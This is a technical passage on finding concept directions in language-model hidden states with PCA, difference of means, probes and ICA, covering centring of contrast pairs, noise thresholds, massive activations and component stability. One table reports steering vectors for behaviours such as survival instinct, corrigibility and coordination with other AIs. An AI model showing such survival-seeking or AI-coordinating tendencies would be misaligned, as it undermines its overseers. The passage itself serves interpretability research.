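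Suppose we keep the running example's Σ and the length of δ but rotate δ. If δ points along (1, 1), the variance along it is 1.9 + 1 = 2.9, and all three methods return (1, 1). If δ points along (1, −1), the variance along it is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, which is less than the 1.9 along (1, 1), so the first component is (1, 1). The probe and δ still point in the same direction and classify 99.9% of examples correctly, but the first component is perpendicular to both and has an accuracy of 50%.

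Conversely, if the first principal component lies exactly along either δ or the discriminant w, all three directions coincide, so the third direction's agreement provides no extra evidence. If the component lies along δ, then δ is an eigenvector of T. Subtracting ¼δδᵀ from T gives Σ and leaves δ an eigenvector, so the discriminant also lies along δ. If the component lies along w, then Tw is a multiple of w. By the identity behind Haufe's formula, Tw is also a multiple of δ, so w lies along δ.

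This doesn't hold for near matches. When the gap in the running example is 10, the first component is within 2.1 degrees of δ, but the discriminant is still 42 degrees away.

### A family of directions from the probe to PCA

The three directions are also members of a single family. Jung (2016), in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction*, chooses the unit vector w that maximises

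(wᵀδ)² (wᵀTw)^(γ − 1)

where γ is a number from zero upwards. The first factor is proportional to the squared covariance between the score and the label, and the second is a power of the score's variance. At γ = 0 the product is proportional to the squared correlation between score and label, so the maximum is the unpenalised least-squares probe. At γ = 1 only the covariance remains, and the maximum is δ. As γ grows without limit, the variance dominates and the maximum approaches the first principal component. Jung adapted the criterion from continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990 to connect ordinary least squares, partial least squares and regression on principal components.

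In the running example the family sweeps from one side of δ to the other:

| γ | Angle from δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least-squares probe) | −42.0° | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | −21.9° | 93.5% |
| 1 (difference of means) | 0° | 84.1% |
| 2 | 13.6° | 79.3% |
| very large (PCA) | 30.5° | 74.0% |

Jung shows that each of these directions has the form of a ridge solution, (T + αI)⁻¹δ, as long as δ has some component along the first eigenvector. As in the previous section, raising α from zero to infinity moves the direction from the least-squares probe to δ. To continue from δ to the PCA direction, α must then rise from minus infinity to minus the largest eigenvalue of T (−2.53 in the example).

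In the example, increasing the ridge penalty reduces the angle between the probe and the first component from 72.5 to 30.5 degrees, even though the probe becomes less accurate. A researcher who reports that a probe agrees with PCA should therefore also report the penalty.

With a finite sample, an intermediate γ may predict better than either extreme. When Jung chose γ by cross-validation on real datasets, the best values were between 0.2 and 2.19.

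### Hidden states, class means and contrast pairs

So far the input has been a set of hidden states from both classes. Many studies decompose something else, often derived from contrast pairs. A contrast pair is two prompts written to differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, such as the same question followed by an honest answer and a dishonest one. Let D be the covariance of the differences h⁺ − h⁻ around their mean, which is δ. For a balanced binary concept, the common inputs lead to these matrices:

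| Input to PCA | Matrix it decomposes | Label information |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden states, centred | Σ + ¼δδᵀ | None |
| The two class means, centred | ¼δδᵀ | Every label |
| Each state minus its pair's midpoint | ¼(δδᵀ + D) | Which examples form a pair |
| Differences within pairs, uncentred | δδᵀ + D | Which examples form a pair |
| Differences with random signs | δδᵀ + D, on average | Which examples form a pair |
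| Differences within pairs, centred | D | Pairs, and which member is positive |

Only the method in the first row is fully unsupervised. The other rows use pairs that someone put together with the concept already in mind, even if the calculation never uses the labels within a pair.

PCA of two class means always returns δ, so its agreement with the difference of means is guaranteed. PCA becomes useful when a concept has many values. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied quantities such as digits and carries in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B during arithmetic. For each quantity, they centred the class means, multiplied each by the square root of that value's share of the examples, and ran an SVD to get the principal components of the weighted means.

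To decide how many components to keep, one study shuffled the labels 1,000 times and kept the components whose singular values exceeded the 99th percentile of the corresponding values from the shuffled data. At least one component passed in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity. But 78% to 91% of pairs of quantities had subspaces that were closer together than expected by chance. Principal component analysis of the class means finds directions along which the classes differ, whether or not the concept causes the difference. In multiplication, for example, the last digit of the answer depends only on the product of the two last digits, so any direction that separates these products can also separate the last digits of the answers.

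### Centring the differences removes δ

Standard PCA subtracts the mean, which is right for raw hidden states. *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) gives the usual reason, that without centring the first component mostly reflects the mean of the data rather than the variation around it. For differences within pairs, however, the mean is δ, so centring removes what the researcher is looking for.

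What remains depends on why the pairs differ from each other. If the i-th difference is cᵢδ + eᵢ, where cᵢ is the strength of the concept in that pair, with average 1, and eᵢ is unrelated nuisance, then

D = var(c)δδᵀ + cov(e)

Centred PCA can still find δ if some pairs express the concept much more strongly than others. If every pair expresses it equally, var(c) is zero and only nuisance variation remains.

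We can add pairs to the running example by letting the nuisance parts of the two members have correlation r, so that D = 2(1 − r)Σ. With r = 0.9, the first component of the uncentred differences is 2.6 degrees from δ. Even random pairing, with r = 0, gives 21 degrees, which is better than the 30.5 degrees from all hidden states. But the first component of the *centred* differences is (1, 1), 45 degrees from δ, for any r below 1. Better-matched pairs make D smaller without changing its principal directions, so they don't help if the differences are centred.

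*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes the case r = 1, in which every positive hidden state equals its negative partner plus the same vector v. The difference of means then recovers v exactly. Centring the differences makes them all zero, so every direction has zero variance and the first principal component is undefined. Without centring, the matrix is vvᵀ, and its first eigenvector is v up to length and sign.

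Either of two simple changes avoids the problem. The first flips the sign of each difference at random, which makes their average close to zero before centring. The second subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members. This leaves half the difference, once with each sign, so the mean is exactly zero and centring does not remove δ. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) implement the midpoint version in EasySteer, a software package for steering, alongside a version that applies PCA to the differences themselves. They choose the sign of the resulting direction so that positive examples have the higher average score.

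Another option is to keep δ and study the variation around it separately. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) writes each steering vector as the overall mean plus a combination of principal components of the deviations from it. One variant in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is riskier. It centres the differences, combines their leading components, and rescales the result to the length of δ, so the final vector's direction comes from the variation that remains after δ is subtracted.

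### Detection and steering with PCA directions

Im and Li compared four kinds of vector on Llama 7B Chat: the mean difference, the first component of the differences, the first component of the hidden states, and a trained classifier's weights. They used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and seeking wealth. For each vector they measured the average probability of the answer showing the behaviour, first while adding the vector at layer 13 and then while subtracting it. The gap between the two results shows how much control each vector gives, in percentage points:

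| Behaviour | Mean difference | PCA of differences | PCA of hidden states | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 55 | 22 | 12 | 20 |
| Corrigibility | 61 | 13 | 1 | 42 |
| One-box tendency | 33 | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusal | 64 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Self-awareness | 50 | 4 | 3 | 23 |
| Survival instinct | 40 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| Wealth seeking | 36 | 9 | 10 | 20 |

The mean difference performs best in every row, usually by a lot. Im and Li connect this to a theorem showing that the mean difference is the constant vector that brings negative hidden states closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. The theorem is correct, but it follows directly from the choice of squared distance and doesn't involve the model's output.

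The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of a vector's direction from the effect of its length. The PCA vectors had length 1, the classifier's vector had the length of one standard deviation along its direction, and the mean difference kept its natural length. Im and Li chose a multiplier for each from the same six values, up to 3. A vector with a good direction would have done badly if it was still too short after scaling, and they say that the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. Their plots of the corrigibility data are better evidence against the PCA directions, because vector length doesn't affect the plots. Positive and negative examples overlapped along both PCA vectors and differed mainly along a direction nearly perpendicular to the first principal component of the differences.

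PCA has done better in other comparisons. Xu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B toward truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 50.6% to 62.7% with PCA and to 56.8% with the mean difference. On the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the mean difference did slightly better, at 60.1% against 59.2% for PCA. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), PCA of the differences was the strongest method in the main comparison. Removing the PCA direction from one type of mean vector lowered steering success by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

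These results are compatible if the studies ran different calculations under the same name. Uncentred PCA of well-matched differences gives nearly the same direction as δ, while centred PCA can give almost any direction. Step length could also explain part of the disagreement. If a paper reports "PCA of differences" without specifying the centring, readers can't tell which estimator was used.

For detecting a concept, where length doesn't matter, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with LAT, a method that uses PCA on contrasting examples. The task was to detect hallucinations from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. On question answering from the HaluEval benchmark, the best single-layer logistic probe was 92.8% accurate and LAT 77.3%. But on HaluEval's general set, the directions from question answering gave accuracies of 80.1% for LAT, 78.6%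 for linear regression and 71.0% for the logistic probe. The logistic probe may have relied on correlations specific to question answering, which a method that fits the labels less closely would be less able to exploit.

### Sampling noise and the detection threshold

PCA finds a first component in any data, including pure noise. Suppose the d coordinates are independent with variance 1, so that no direction is special. The variances PCA measures in a sample will still be unequal, since it picks out the directions along which the examples happen to spread. According to the Marčenko–Pastur law, the largest is close to

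(1 + √(d/n))²

when d and n are both large. With d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, this is 9.1. The first component of pure noise thus appears to have nine times the variance it really has, and over 3,000 directions appear to have none.

Now add a binary concept, which increases the variance along δ by θ = ¼‖δ‖². Random matrix theory gives a sharp threshold for this setting. If θ is below √(d/n), the concept doesn't produce an eigenvalue above the noise, and the cosine between the first component and δ tends to zero as d and n grow together. Above the threshold the squared cosine tends to

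(1 − d/(nθ²)) / (1 + d/(nθ))

With the same d and n, the threshold is 2.02, which requires a gap of at least 2.85 between the class means.

The sample difference of means has no such threshold. With balanced classes, its sampling noise has a squared length of about 4d/n, so its squared cosine with the true δ is about 1/(1 + d/(nθ)). This is PCA's formula without the factor in the numerator, and that factor is therefore the price of ignoring the labels:

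| Gap between class means | Best possible accuracy | Cosine of first component with δ | Cosine of sample δ with true δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1% | about 0 | 0.44 |
| 2.85 | 92.3% | about 0 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With 1,000 examples, PCA can barely find a concept that an ideal classifier could read with 92% accuracy. When the gap between the class means is large, the labels hardly help, so PCA works about as well as the difference of means.

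Both also remain at an angle to the true direction even when the gap is quite large. Jung proves that the same cosine formula holds for a range of sample continuum directions as the number of coordinates grows and the number of examples stays fixed. In that limit, classification can become perfect even though the angle does not shrink to zero.

Real hidden states don't have equal variance in all directions, so these numbers are only a guide. A few strong nuisance directions can rank above the concept no matter how many examples there are. The noise edge still works as a rough check on what lies outside the estimated subspace. Kumar and colleagues used the Marčenko–Pastur law to compare the largest eigenvalue there with the level that noise alone would produce.

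A component can be well above the noise and still be unstable if another has nearly the same variance. For Gaussian data with more examples than coordinates, sampling error typically rotates component i toward component j by about

√(λᵢλⱼ/n) / |λᵢ − λⱼ|

radians, as long as the result is small. In the running example the eigenvalues are far apart, and 1,000 examples fix the first component to within about a degree. If the two variances were 1.05 and 1, the formula would give 0.65 radians, or 37 degrees, which is too large for the approximation but shows that the individual components mean very little. The plane they span can still be stable if both variances are far from the third. It therefore makes sense to cut off the list of components at a large gap between eigenvalues and to compare whole subspaces, not the individual components inside them.

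### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

In transformers, the first component is often unrelated to the content of the text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a pattern researchers have found in every model they have examined. A few coordinates have values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, mostly at a single token position, and these values hardly change between inputs.

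If every hidden state came from that position, the value would be constant and centring would remove it. When a dataset mixes positions, centring no longer removes it, and it can dominate the variance. Suppose d = 4,096, ordinary coordinates have variance 1, and one coordinate equals 1,000 for one token in 100. That coordinate has a variance of about 9,900, which is 71% of the total, so the first component mainly separates those tokens from the rest.

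Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance explained by the first component in the middle layers of ten models, using Wikipedia text. It ranged from 70% in Gemma 2 9B to 99.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen. Dropping the first token is therefore a sensible precaution, but researchers need to check the eigenvalues afterwards to see whether it worked.

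Such a dominant component makes the usual "variance explained" figures misleading. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen's hidden states but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. Likewise, in PCA, if the first component explains 97% of the variance and the first ten together explain 98%, the other nine explain only a third of the remaining variance. Also reporting the shares with the first component removed would make this visible.

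Studies that take one hidden state per text, such as the one at the last token, mostly avoid the first-token problem. Some coordinates of these hidden states can still have unusually large variance, which affects PCA in the same way as the change of units in the running example. Standardising reduces the influence of these coordinates. Subtracting one member of each contrast pair from the other also reduces it if the large values are similar in both.

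### Do the largest components carry factual relations?

Because of massive activations, the first component can be irrelevant to a concept, but the next few might still hold most of the useful information. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested this by comparing transformers with state-space models such as Mamba, which use a recurrent state instead of attention to carry information along the text. The transformers' hidden states varied mostly along one direction, while the variance in the state-space models was spread much more evenly. In Jamba2, a hybrid of the two designs, the first component's share of the variance rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed.

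The test used Wikipedia sentences that express a relation, such as the genre of a television series or the official language of a country. In a sentence about *The Simpsons*, the object of the relation might be "sitcom". Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes to identify the object from the hidden state at its last token. For each relation, they ran PCA on the hidden states and retrained the probes, either after removing the top k components or after keeping only those.

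Removing the dominant directions lowered accuracy by similar amounts in the transformers and the state-space models, and keeping only the top components also had similar effects in both. If the transformers' dominant directions mainly encoded the relations, removing them should have lowered the transformers' accuracy much more than the state-space models'. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that the dominant directions are not the primary axes for factual knowledge and reflect broader properties of the representation space.

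The comparison gives firmer support to a narrower claim, that a direction with a very large share of the variance doesn't hold an equally large share of the information. Accuracy fell when the top components were removed, so they do contain some information. The probes also took the hidden state at the object's own token as input, so their accuracy may partly reflect the identity of the word instead of the relation. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe the evidence as correlational, since a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. Still, even if the top ten components explain most of the variance, that is no reason to expect them to contain most of the concept.

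## Running independent component analysis and choosing components

High variance is a poor guide to where a concept lies, and ICA does not use it. ICA rescales the hidden states to have the same variance in every direction, then rotates them to make the scores along the axes as non-Gaussian as possible. If the data consist of two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, one component has the best classifier's weights as its reading direction and δ as its writing direction, even though ICA uses no labels. In practice, the result also depends on how common each class is, how many examples there are, and how the researcher chooses one component from hundreds.

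### Centring, whitening and rotating

Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, trace ICA to Comon (1994) and to the problem of separating the voices in a recording of several people speaking at once. The model is

h − m = s₁a₁ + … + sₖaₖ

where the sources s₁ to sₖ are random variables and a₁ to aₖ are fixed vectors. This is the additive model of a hidden state with one further requirement, that the sources are statistically independent. Nuisance variables count as sources too.

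The first step is to subtract the mean m. The second is whitening, which means running PCA, keeping k components and dividing the score on each by its standard deviation. If the columns of U are the components and the diagonal matrix Λ holds their variances, then

x = K(h − m), with K = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ

x has variance 1 in every direction, and its scores along perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Both facts remain true after any rotation, so we can't identify the right rotation from the covariance.

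The third step is to find the rotation W that makes the scores s = Wx least Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a direction that mixes several sources looks more Gaussian than one that isolates a single source.

The usual algorithm is FastICA, which Hyvärinen introduced in 1999. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, write its objective as

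maximise the average over examples of Σⱼ G(sⱼ), over rotations W, with G(s) = log cosh s

G is close to s²/2 for small scores and grows like |s| for large ones, so outliers count for less than they would with a fourth power. The word "maximise" needs some care. The average of G is about 0.375 for a standard Gaussian, usually more for a score with two balanced clusters and less for one with heavy tails. FastICA can settle on either kind of departure. It updates each row w of W by

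w ← average of x·g(wᵀx) − w · average of g′(wᵀx)

where g is the derivative of G, here tanh. It then makes the rows perpendicular and of length 1 again, and repeats until they stop changing.

Comon's condition for a unique answer is that at most one source is Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 have a circular joint distribution, so every rotation within their plane fits equally well. Even when the condition holds, three things stay undetermined:

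- The sign of a component is arbitrary, because flipping both sⱼ and aⱼ leaves the data unchanged.
- The scale is arbitrary for the same reason, and the convention is to give every source variance 1.
- The order is arbitrary. Musil and Mareček contrast this with PCA of word embeddings, where the variances provide a ranking and the first component typically separates verbs from nouns.

If the data have fewer true sources than ICA has components, the extra components contain only noise. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024), which applied ICA to Llama 3 70B, warns of this for hidden states.

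### The reading map and the writing map

ICA produces a reading direction and a writing direction for every component. The reading directions are the rows of R = WK, which Liu and Han call the reading map. The writing directions are the columns of the writing map D = R†, the pseudoinverse of R, and they estimate the vectors a₁ to aₖ.

If T is the total covariance used in the whitening, then D = TRᵀ. Each writing direction is therefore T times the corresponding reading direction, which is Haufe and colleagues' formula for a pattern. Comparing an ICA writing direction with the pattern computed from its own weights tests nothing, because the two are equal by construction.

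The components are perpendicular only in whitened coordinates. In the original coordinates, neither the reading directions nor the writing directions have to be.

### All the components together span the PCA subspace

Written out in full, the two maps are

R = WΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and D = UΛ^(1/2)Wᵀ

Because W and Λ are invertible, the rows of R and the columns of D each span the same subspace as the columns of U. If a researcher keeps 50 principal components and then uses all 50 ICA components, the PCA and ICA subspaces are identical for any data. If k = d, both are the whole space. If k = 1, there is nothing to rotate, and ICA returns the first principal component.

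ICA and PCA can therefore give different subspaces only when a subset of components is selected. Any j selected ICA components still lie inside the k-dimensional PCA subspace used for whitening, so every principal angle between their span and that subspace is zero. A fair comparison uses j principal components chosen by a comparable rule.

The initial PCA also limits what ICA can recover. If part of δ lies outside the first k components, no rotation can restore it.

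### Recovering the discriminant without labels

Suppose again that a binary concept has two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ, and keep all d coordinates. Whitening changes the difference of means from δ to Kδ and the total covariance from T to the identity. The within-class covariance becomes

I − ¼(Kδ)(Kδ)ᵀ

Along any direction perpendicular to Kδ, the scores are now standard Gaussian and independent of the class. Only the direction of Kδ has two clusters.

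Let s be the score along Kδ, and let c be the cosine between Kδ and some other unit vector w. The score along w is

wᵀx = c·s + √(1 − c²)·g

where g is a standard Gaussian variable independent of s. We can measure non-Gaussianity by excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a standardised score minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, negative for two balanced clusters and positive for heavy tails. For the sum above,

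excess kurtosis of wᵀx = c⁴ × excess kurtosis of s

This is largest in absolute value when c is 1 or −1, so the most non-Gaussian direction is Kδ. In the original coordinates, its reading direction is KᵀKδ = T⁻¹δ, which points the same way as the discriminant Σ⁻¹δ. Multiplying by T gives the writing direction, δ.

Statisticians have known for some time how to recover a discriminant direction from unlabeled data. Peña and Prieto (2001) proposed finding clusters by projecting data onto the directions with the smallest and largest kurtosis. *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) credits them with proving that this recovers the discriminant, and adds a proof that the two-class Gaussian mixture is itself an ICA model. *Invariant co‐ordinate selection* (Tyler, Critchley and colleagues, 2009) used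 a related method that compares two different estimates of the data's scatter. For mixtures of elliptical distributions, a subset of the method's components spans the discriminant subspace, even without class labels.

A concept may also vary by degrees instead of falling into two classes. *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (2026) studies a continuous variable that changes both the mean and the variance of Gaussian data. Under a monotonicity condition, the direction with the largest excess kurtosis is again the covariance-adjusted one. It matches the direction of the mean shift only if the Gaussian part has equal variance in every direction.

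The derivation requires the nuisance variation to be Gaussian. Having d − 1 Gaussian directions violates Comon's condition, but only the nuisance components become arbitrary, and the concept's component is still unique. Real datasets also contain topics, names and formats, each of which may form clusters or heavy tails. If these sources are independent of the concept, ICA can recover them as separate components, so the concept is one of many non-Gaussian components. If they are correlated with the concept, ICA's independence assumption fails. Partly for this reason, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid that assumption in *Concept Component Analysis*. They allow concepts to depend on each other and show that hidden states are approximately linear mixtures of the concepts' log-probabilities given the text, under conditions that include the text determining its concepts almost exactly. To separate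 the mixture, they assume that few concepts are active at once.

### Solving the running example

We can write any hidden state in the running example as

(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ − 0.9h₂)·(1, 0) + h₂·(0.9, 1)

The first coefficient is the best probe's score, whose values form one cluster for each tense. The second, h₂, is Gaussian and independent of the first. These coefficients are the two sources, up to scale, so ICA finds a tense component and a nuisance component. The tense component's reading direction is the discriminant, (1, −0.9), and its writing direction is δ, (1, 0). The nuisance component has reading direction (0, 1) and writing direction (0.9, 1).

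| Component | Share of score variance due to tense | Excess kurtosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 29% | −0.17 | 74.0% |
| Second principal component | 55% | −0.60 | 86.4% |
| ICA tense component | 84% | −1.41 | 98.9% |
| ICA nuisance component | 0% | 0 | 50.0% |

Each share is the squared correlation between a component's score and the label, and both pairs of shares add up to 84%. Because the scores are uncorrelated, this sum is the R² of an unpenalised linear probe that uses both components. The PCA and ICA pairs contain the same total information about tense, but PCA splits it between two components while ICA puts it all in one.

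The example also shows that ICA and the probe can seem to disagree even when both are exactly right. ICA's writing direction, like δ, is 42 degrees from the probe's weights. ICA's reading direction should be compared with the probe's weights, and its writing direction with δ.

### Why a class share of 21% is a problem

Suppose the smaller class makes up a share p of the examples, and let q be the share of the discriminant score's variance that comes from the concept. The excess kurtosis of the score is then

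q² · [1 − 6p(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

The excess kurtosis is zero along every direction, however far apart the classes are, when p(1 − p) = 1/6, which gives p = (3 − √3)/6, or about 21.1%. It is negative for more balanced classes and positive for less balanced ones. Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues (2024) give the same threshold in *Invariant Coordinate Selection and Fisher Discriminant Subspace* and credit it to Tyler and colleagues.

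Radojičić and colleagues calculated how much precision a researcher loses by using squared excess kurtosis instead of labels. In large samples, the errors of the two estimates have the same covariance up to a constant, so the constant is the factor by which the number of examples must grow. For the running example, their formula gives:

| Share of smaller class | Excess kurtosis of discriminant score | Examples needed, relative to LDA with labels |
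|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.41 | 2.1 times |
| 30% | −0.82 | 10 times |
| 21.1% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 10% | 2.19 | 5.4 times |

These factors are low because the tense classes are easy to separate. For balanced classes that the best classifier can separate with only 84% accuracy, the factor is 13, and at 69% accuracy it is 211. ICA can in principle replace the labels for a concept that forms clear clusters, but it can hardly do so for one that a probe can barely detect.

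When one class makes up 21% of the data, excess kurtosis is zero, but the scores still form two clusters and are noticeably skewed, so another measure can find them. Skewness, in turn, is zero when the classes are balanced. Radojičić and colleagues recommend a weighted sum of squared skewness and squared excess kurtosis, with a weight of about 0.8 on skewness. This sum is never zero along the discriminant. It performed well overall in their simulations, but still poorly near 21%. *Unsupervised linear discrimination using skewness* (2025) cites an extension of the skewness approach to several classes and to non-Gaussian mixtures whose components differ only in their means. The log cosh function in FastICA has a weak point similar to that of kurtosis, at a share of roughly 22–23% when the classes are far apart.

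In studies of hidden states, researchers usually set p, the fraction of examples that contain the concept, when they build the dataset. The same concept in the same network can produce two clusters in a balanced set of contrast pairs and a heavy tail in ordinary text, where it is rare. At intermediate values of p, a kurtosis search may miss the concept.

Concepts with more than two values are harder to analyze. In simulations with six coordinates, Becquart and colleagues found that balanced classes gave a distinct component for every dimension of the discriminant subspace. With unequal classes, the result depended on every class's share and position, but failures seemed rare. However, Franceschini and Loperfido (2026) note in *Some remarks on kurtosis projection pursuit for clustering* that with more than two clusters, the search tends to detect just two. Excess kurtosis can also be zero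 for a graded concept. With three evenly spaced values, such as negative, neutral and positive sentiment, this happens when two thirds of the examples have the middle value and one sixth have each outer value.

### Non-Gaussian directions in pure noise

With too few examples, ICA can find apparent structure even in noise. If n examples span n − 1 dimensions and we keep all n − 1, projecting the whitened data onto a single direction can produce any set of n scores with mean 0 and variance 1. The best achievable scores are then the same for every dataset and depend only on the contrast function G. Some direction will separate the examples by tense, but random labels can be separated just as cleanly.

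Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, prove that if the number of examples n is even and the data contain at least n − 1 dimensions of pure Gaussian noise, some direction within the noise has a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2, the lowest possible value. Half the examples project to one point along this direction and half to another, even though its true excess kurtosis is zero. With fewer noise dimensions, false minima still occur, and they deepen as dimensions are added. Checking such a direction on fresh data shows that it is false, because the two clusters disappear, but doesn't identify the right direction.

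The remedy is to search fewer dimensions. Grozavescu and Girolami show that if the true excess kurtosis is negative, restricting the search to the subspace that contains the signal loses nothing. Ignoring logarithmic and problem-dependent factors, the number of examples that suffices for a good estimate is then proportional to the number of dimensions searched divided by the squared excess kurtosis.

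The true subspace is unknown for hidden states, so the natural substitute is to estimate it with PCA, which has its own detection threshold. Grozavescu and Girolami compared the signal strength PCA needs to find the subspace with the strength a kurtosis search needs to find the direction within the true subspace. The kurtosis search needed only 0.42 times the signal strength that PCA did with 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 examples, but 2.26 times as much with 32 dimensions and 262,144 examples. Finding the subspace is therefore harder than finding the direction when examples are scarce relative to dimensions, and easier when they are plentiful. The crossover point depends on the details of the setup, and these simulations had no nuisance direction with more variance than the signal. Such directions are common in hidden states, so PCA with a small k may discard the concept before ICA starts.

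A large k has a drawback too, because the kurtosis search then needs a stronger signal. The required strength grew by a factor of about 2.5 as the number of searched dimensions rose from 2 to 32, judging by the fitted exponent of 0.325. The theoretical exponent of 1/8 would give a factor of 1.4.

### ICA on language models at scale

Before language models, researchers used ICA to find interpretable components in images and brain scans. Yamagiwa and colleagues (2023) used it to find them in word embeddings. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) applied ICA to 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words in each of three languages, English, Japanese and Chinese. It described each component by its three highest-scoring words and examined whether components were consistent within a language and between languages.

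Liu and Han argue that ICA is rarely used on large language models partly because standard software often fails on their hidden states. They collected one million hidden states per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, at random token positions in a general text collection. This gives more than 400 examples per coordinate, so the kind of noise just described should be much less of a problem.

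Their pipeline changes standard FastICA in three ways. It divides each hidden state by its length before centring, which reduces the influence of outlier activations. It accepts a layer if at least 95% of the components have stopped changing, whereas the usual rule requires all of them, and it flags the rest as unstable. If a layer still fails, the pipeline halves the number of components and tries again. Liu and Han tested the first two changes on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small:

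| Acceptance rule | Layers accepted, raw hidden states | Layers accepted, after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| All components stable | 2 | 8 |
| At least 95% stable | 6 | 10 |

If a run is accepted, the algorithm has settled, but the components may not be real. Nine normalised layers passed the strict rule with only 1,000 hidden states, barely more than GPT-2 Small's 768 coordinates. Only eight passed with a million, although the components from 1,000 states must contain far more sampling noise.

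Dividing by length also means that the scores apply to normalised hidden states and the writing map returns to normalised space. Anyone comparing these components with δ or a probe should therefore calculate δ and the probe from normalised hidden states too.

To check whether the components had a clear meaning, expert annotators labelled 50 randomly chosen stable components from each model. They looked at high-scoring examples and wrote prompts that should or shouldn't activate the component. For example, replacing "after" with "when" in a sentence about playing after homework changed one GPT-2 component's score at that word from −22.4 to −1.0. Of the 150 components, 127 received a high-confidence label, 8 medium, 7 low, and 8 had no clear meaning. A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

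This is good evidence that most stable components respond to patterns people can describe, but weaker evidence about concept subspaces. The second expert knew the first label, and the audit covered only ICA components, so we can't infer from it how often annotators would find a convincing label for a principal component. Many of the labels also described something narrower than a concept, with 54 of the 150 components tied mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases.

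Sparse probing gives a direct comparison with PCA. For each classification task, the benchmark ranks components by how strongly their average scores differ between classes, then trains a probe on the top few. Across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA consistently did better than PCA and was competitive with public sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries contain many more features. The result has a simple interpretation because a full set of ICA components and a full set of principal components span the same space. ICA's advantage can't come from holding more linear information about the classes. It comes from concentrating the information in fewer components, as in the running example. (The match isn't exact, since the benchmark splits each score into a positive and a negative part before averaging over tokens.)

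Liu and Han also note that FastICA returns at most d components, so it can't produce as many features as a sparse autoencoder. For difficult layers it returned fewer than d, in which case a hidden state can be reconstructed only approximately from its scores. They add that the components show what is present at a layer but not what the layer computes.

A concept didn't always correspond to a single component. In a paragraph that used "bank" in both its financial and its riverside sense, each occurrence activated a mixture of components for finance, water, places, phrase structure and position in the document. A researcher looking for the "financial sense" subspace would have to decide how many of these to include.

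### Choosing components and checking their stability

The choice of components can affect the result as much as the fit does. A workable procedure is:

1. Fix the preprocessing, the number of components k and the function G before looking at any concept labels. Use many times more examples than k.
2. Fit ICA from several random starts on the same data, then again on separate halves of the data.
3. Match the components between runs by the correlation of their scores, ignoring sign. For reading directions r and r′ with unit-variance scores this is |rᵀTr′|.
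4. Keep components that reappear in nearly all the runs, and report the fraction that did.
5. Choose the concept's component with one set of labelled examples and evaluate it on another, stating how many candidates there were.

Rerunning ICA from random starting points shows whether the algorithm stops at different local optima, which Radojičić and colleagues describe as a notorious problem for this kind of search. A direction that fits sampling noise can recur in every restart on the same data, so detecting it requires a different sample. As with PCA, two components can change between runs while the plane they span stays stable. Nearly Gaussian components are expected to be unstable, since nothing in the data fixes their rotation.

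Restarts can also agree on everything except the concept. With the fourth power in place of G, one update of the algorithm on two-class data gives

κc³ · Kδ/‖Kδ‖

where κ is the excess kurtosis of the discriminant score and c is the starting vector's cosine with Kδ. With unlimited data, a single step therefore reaches the right direction from any start with c ≠ 0. But in 4,096 dimensions a random start typically has a cosine of about 1/64. With the running example's κ of −1.41, the pull toward the concept has a length of about 0.000005, while a million examples leave a sampling error of about 0.004 in each coordinate. The algorithm could easily miss a perfectly good tense component in every run.

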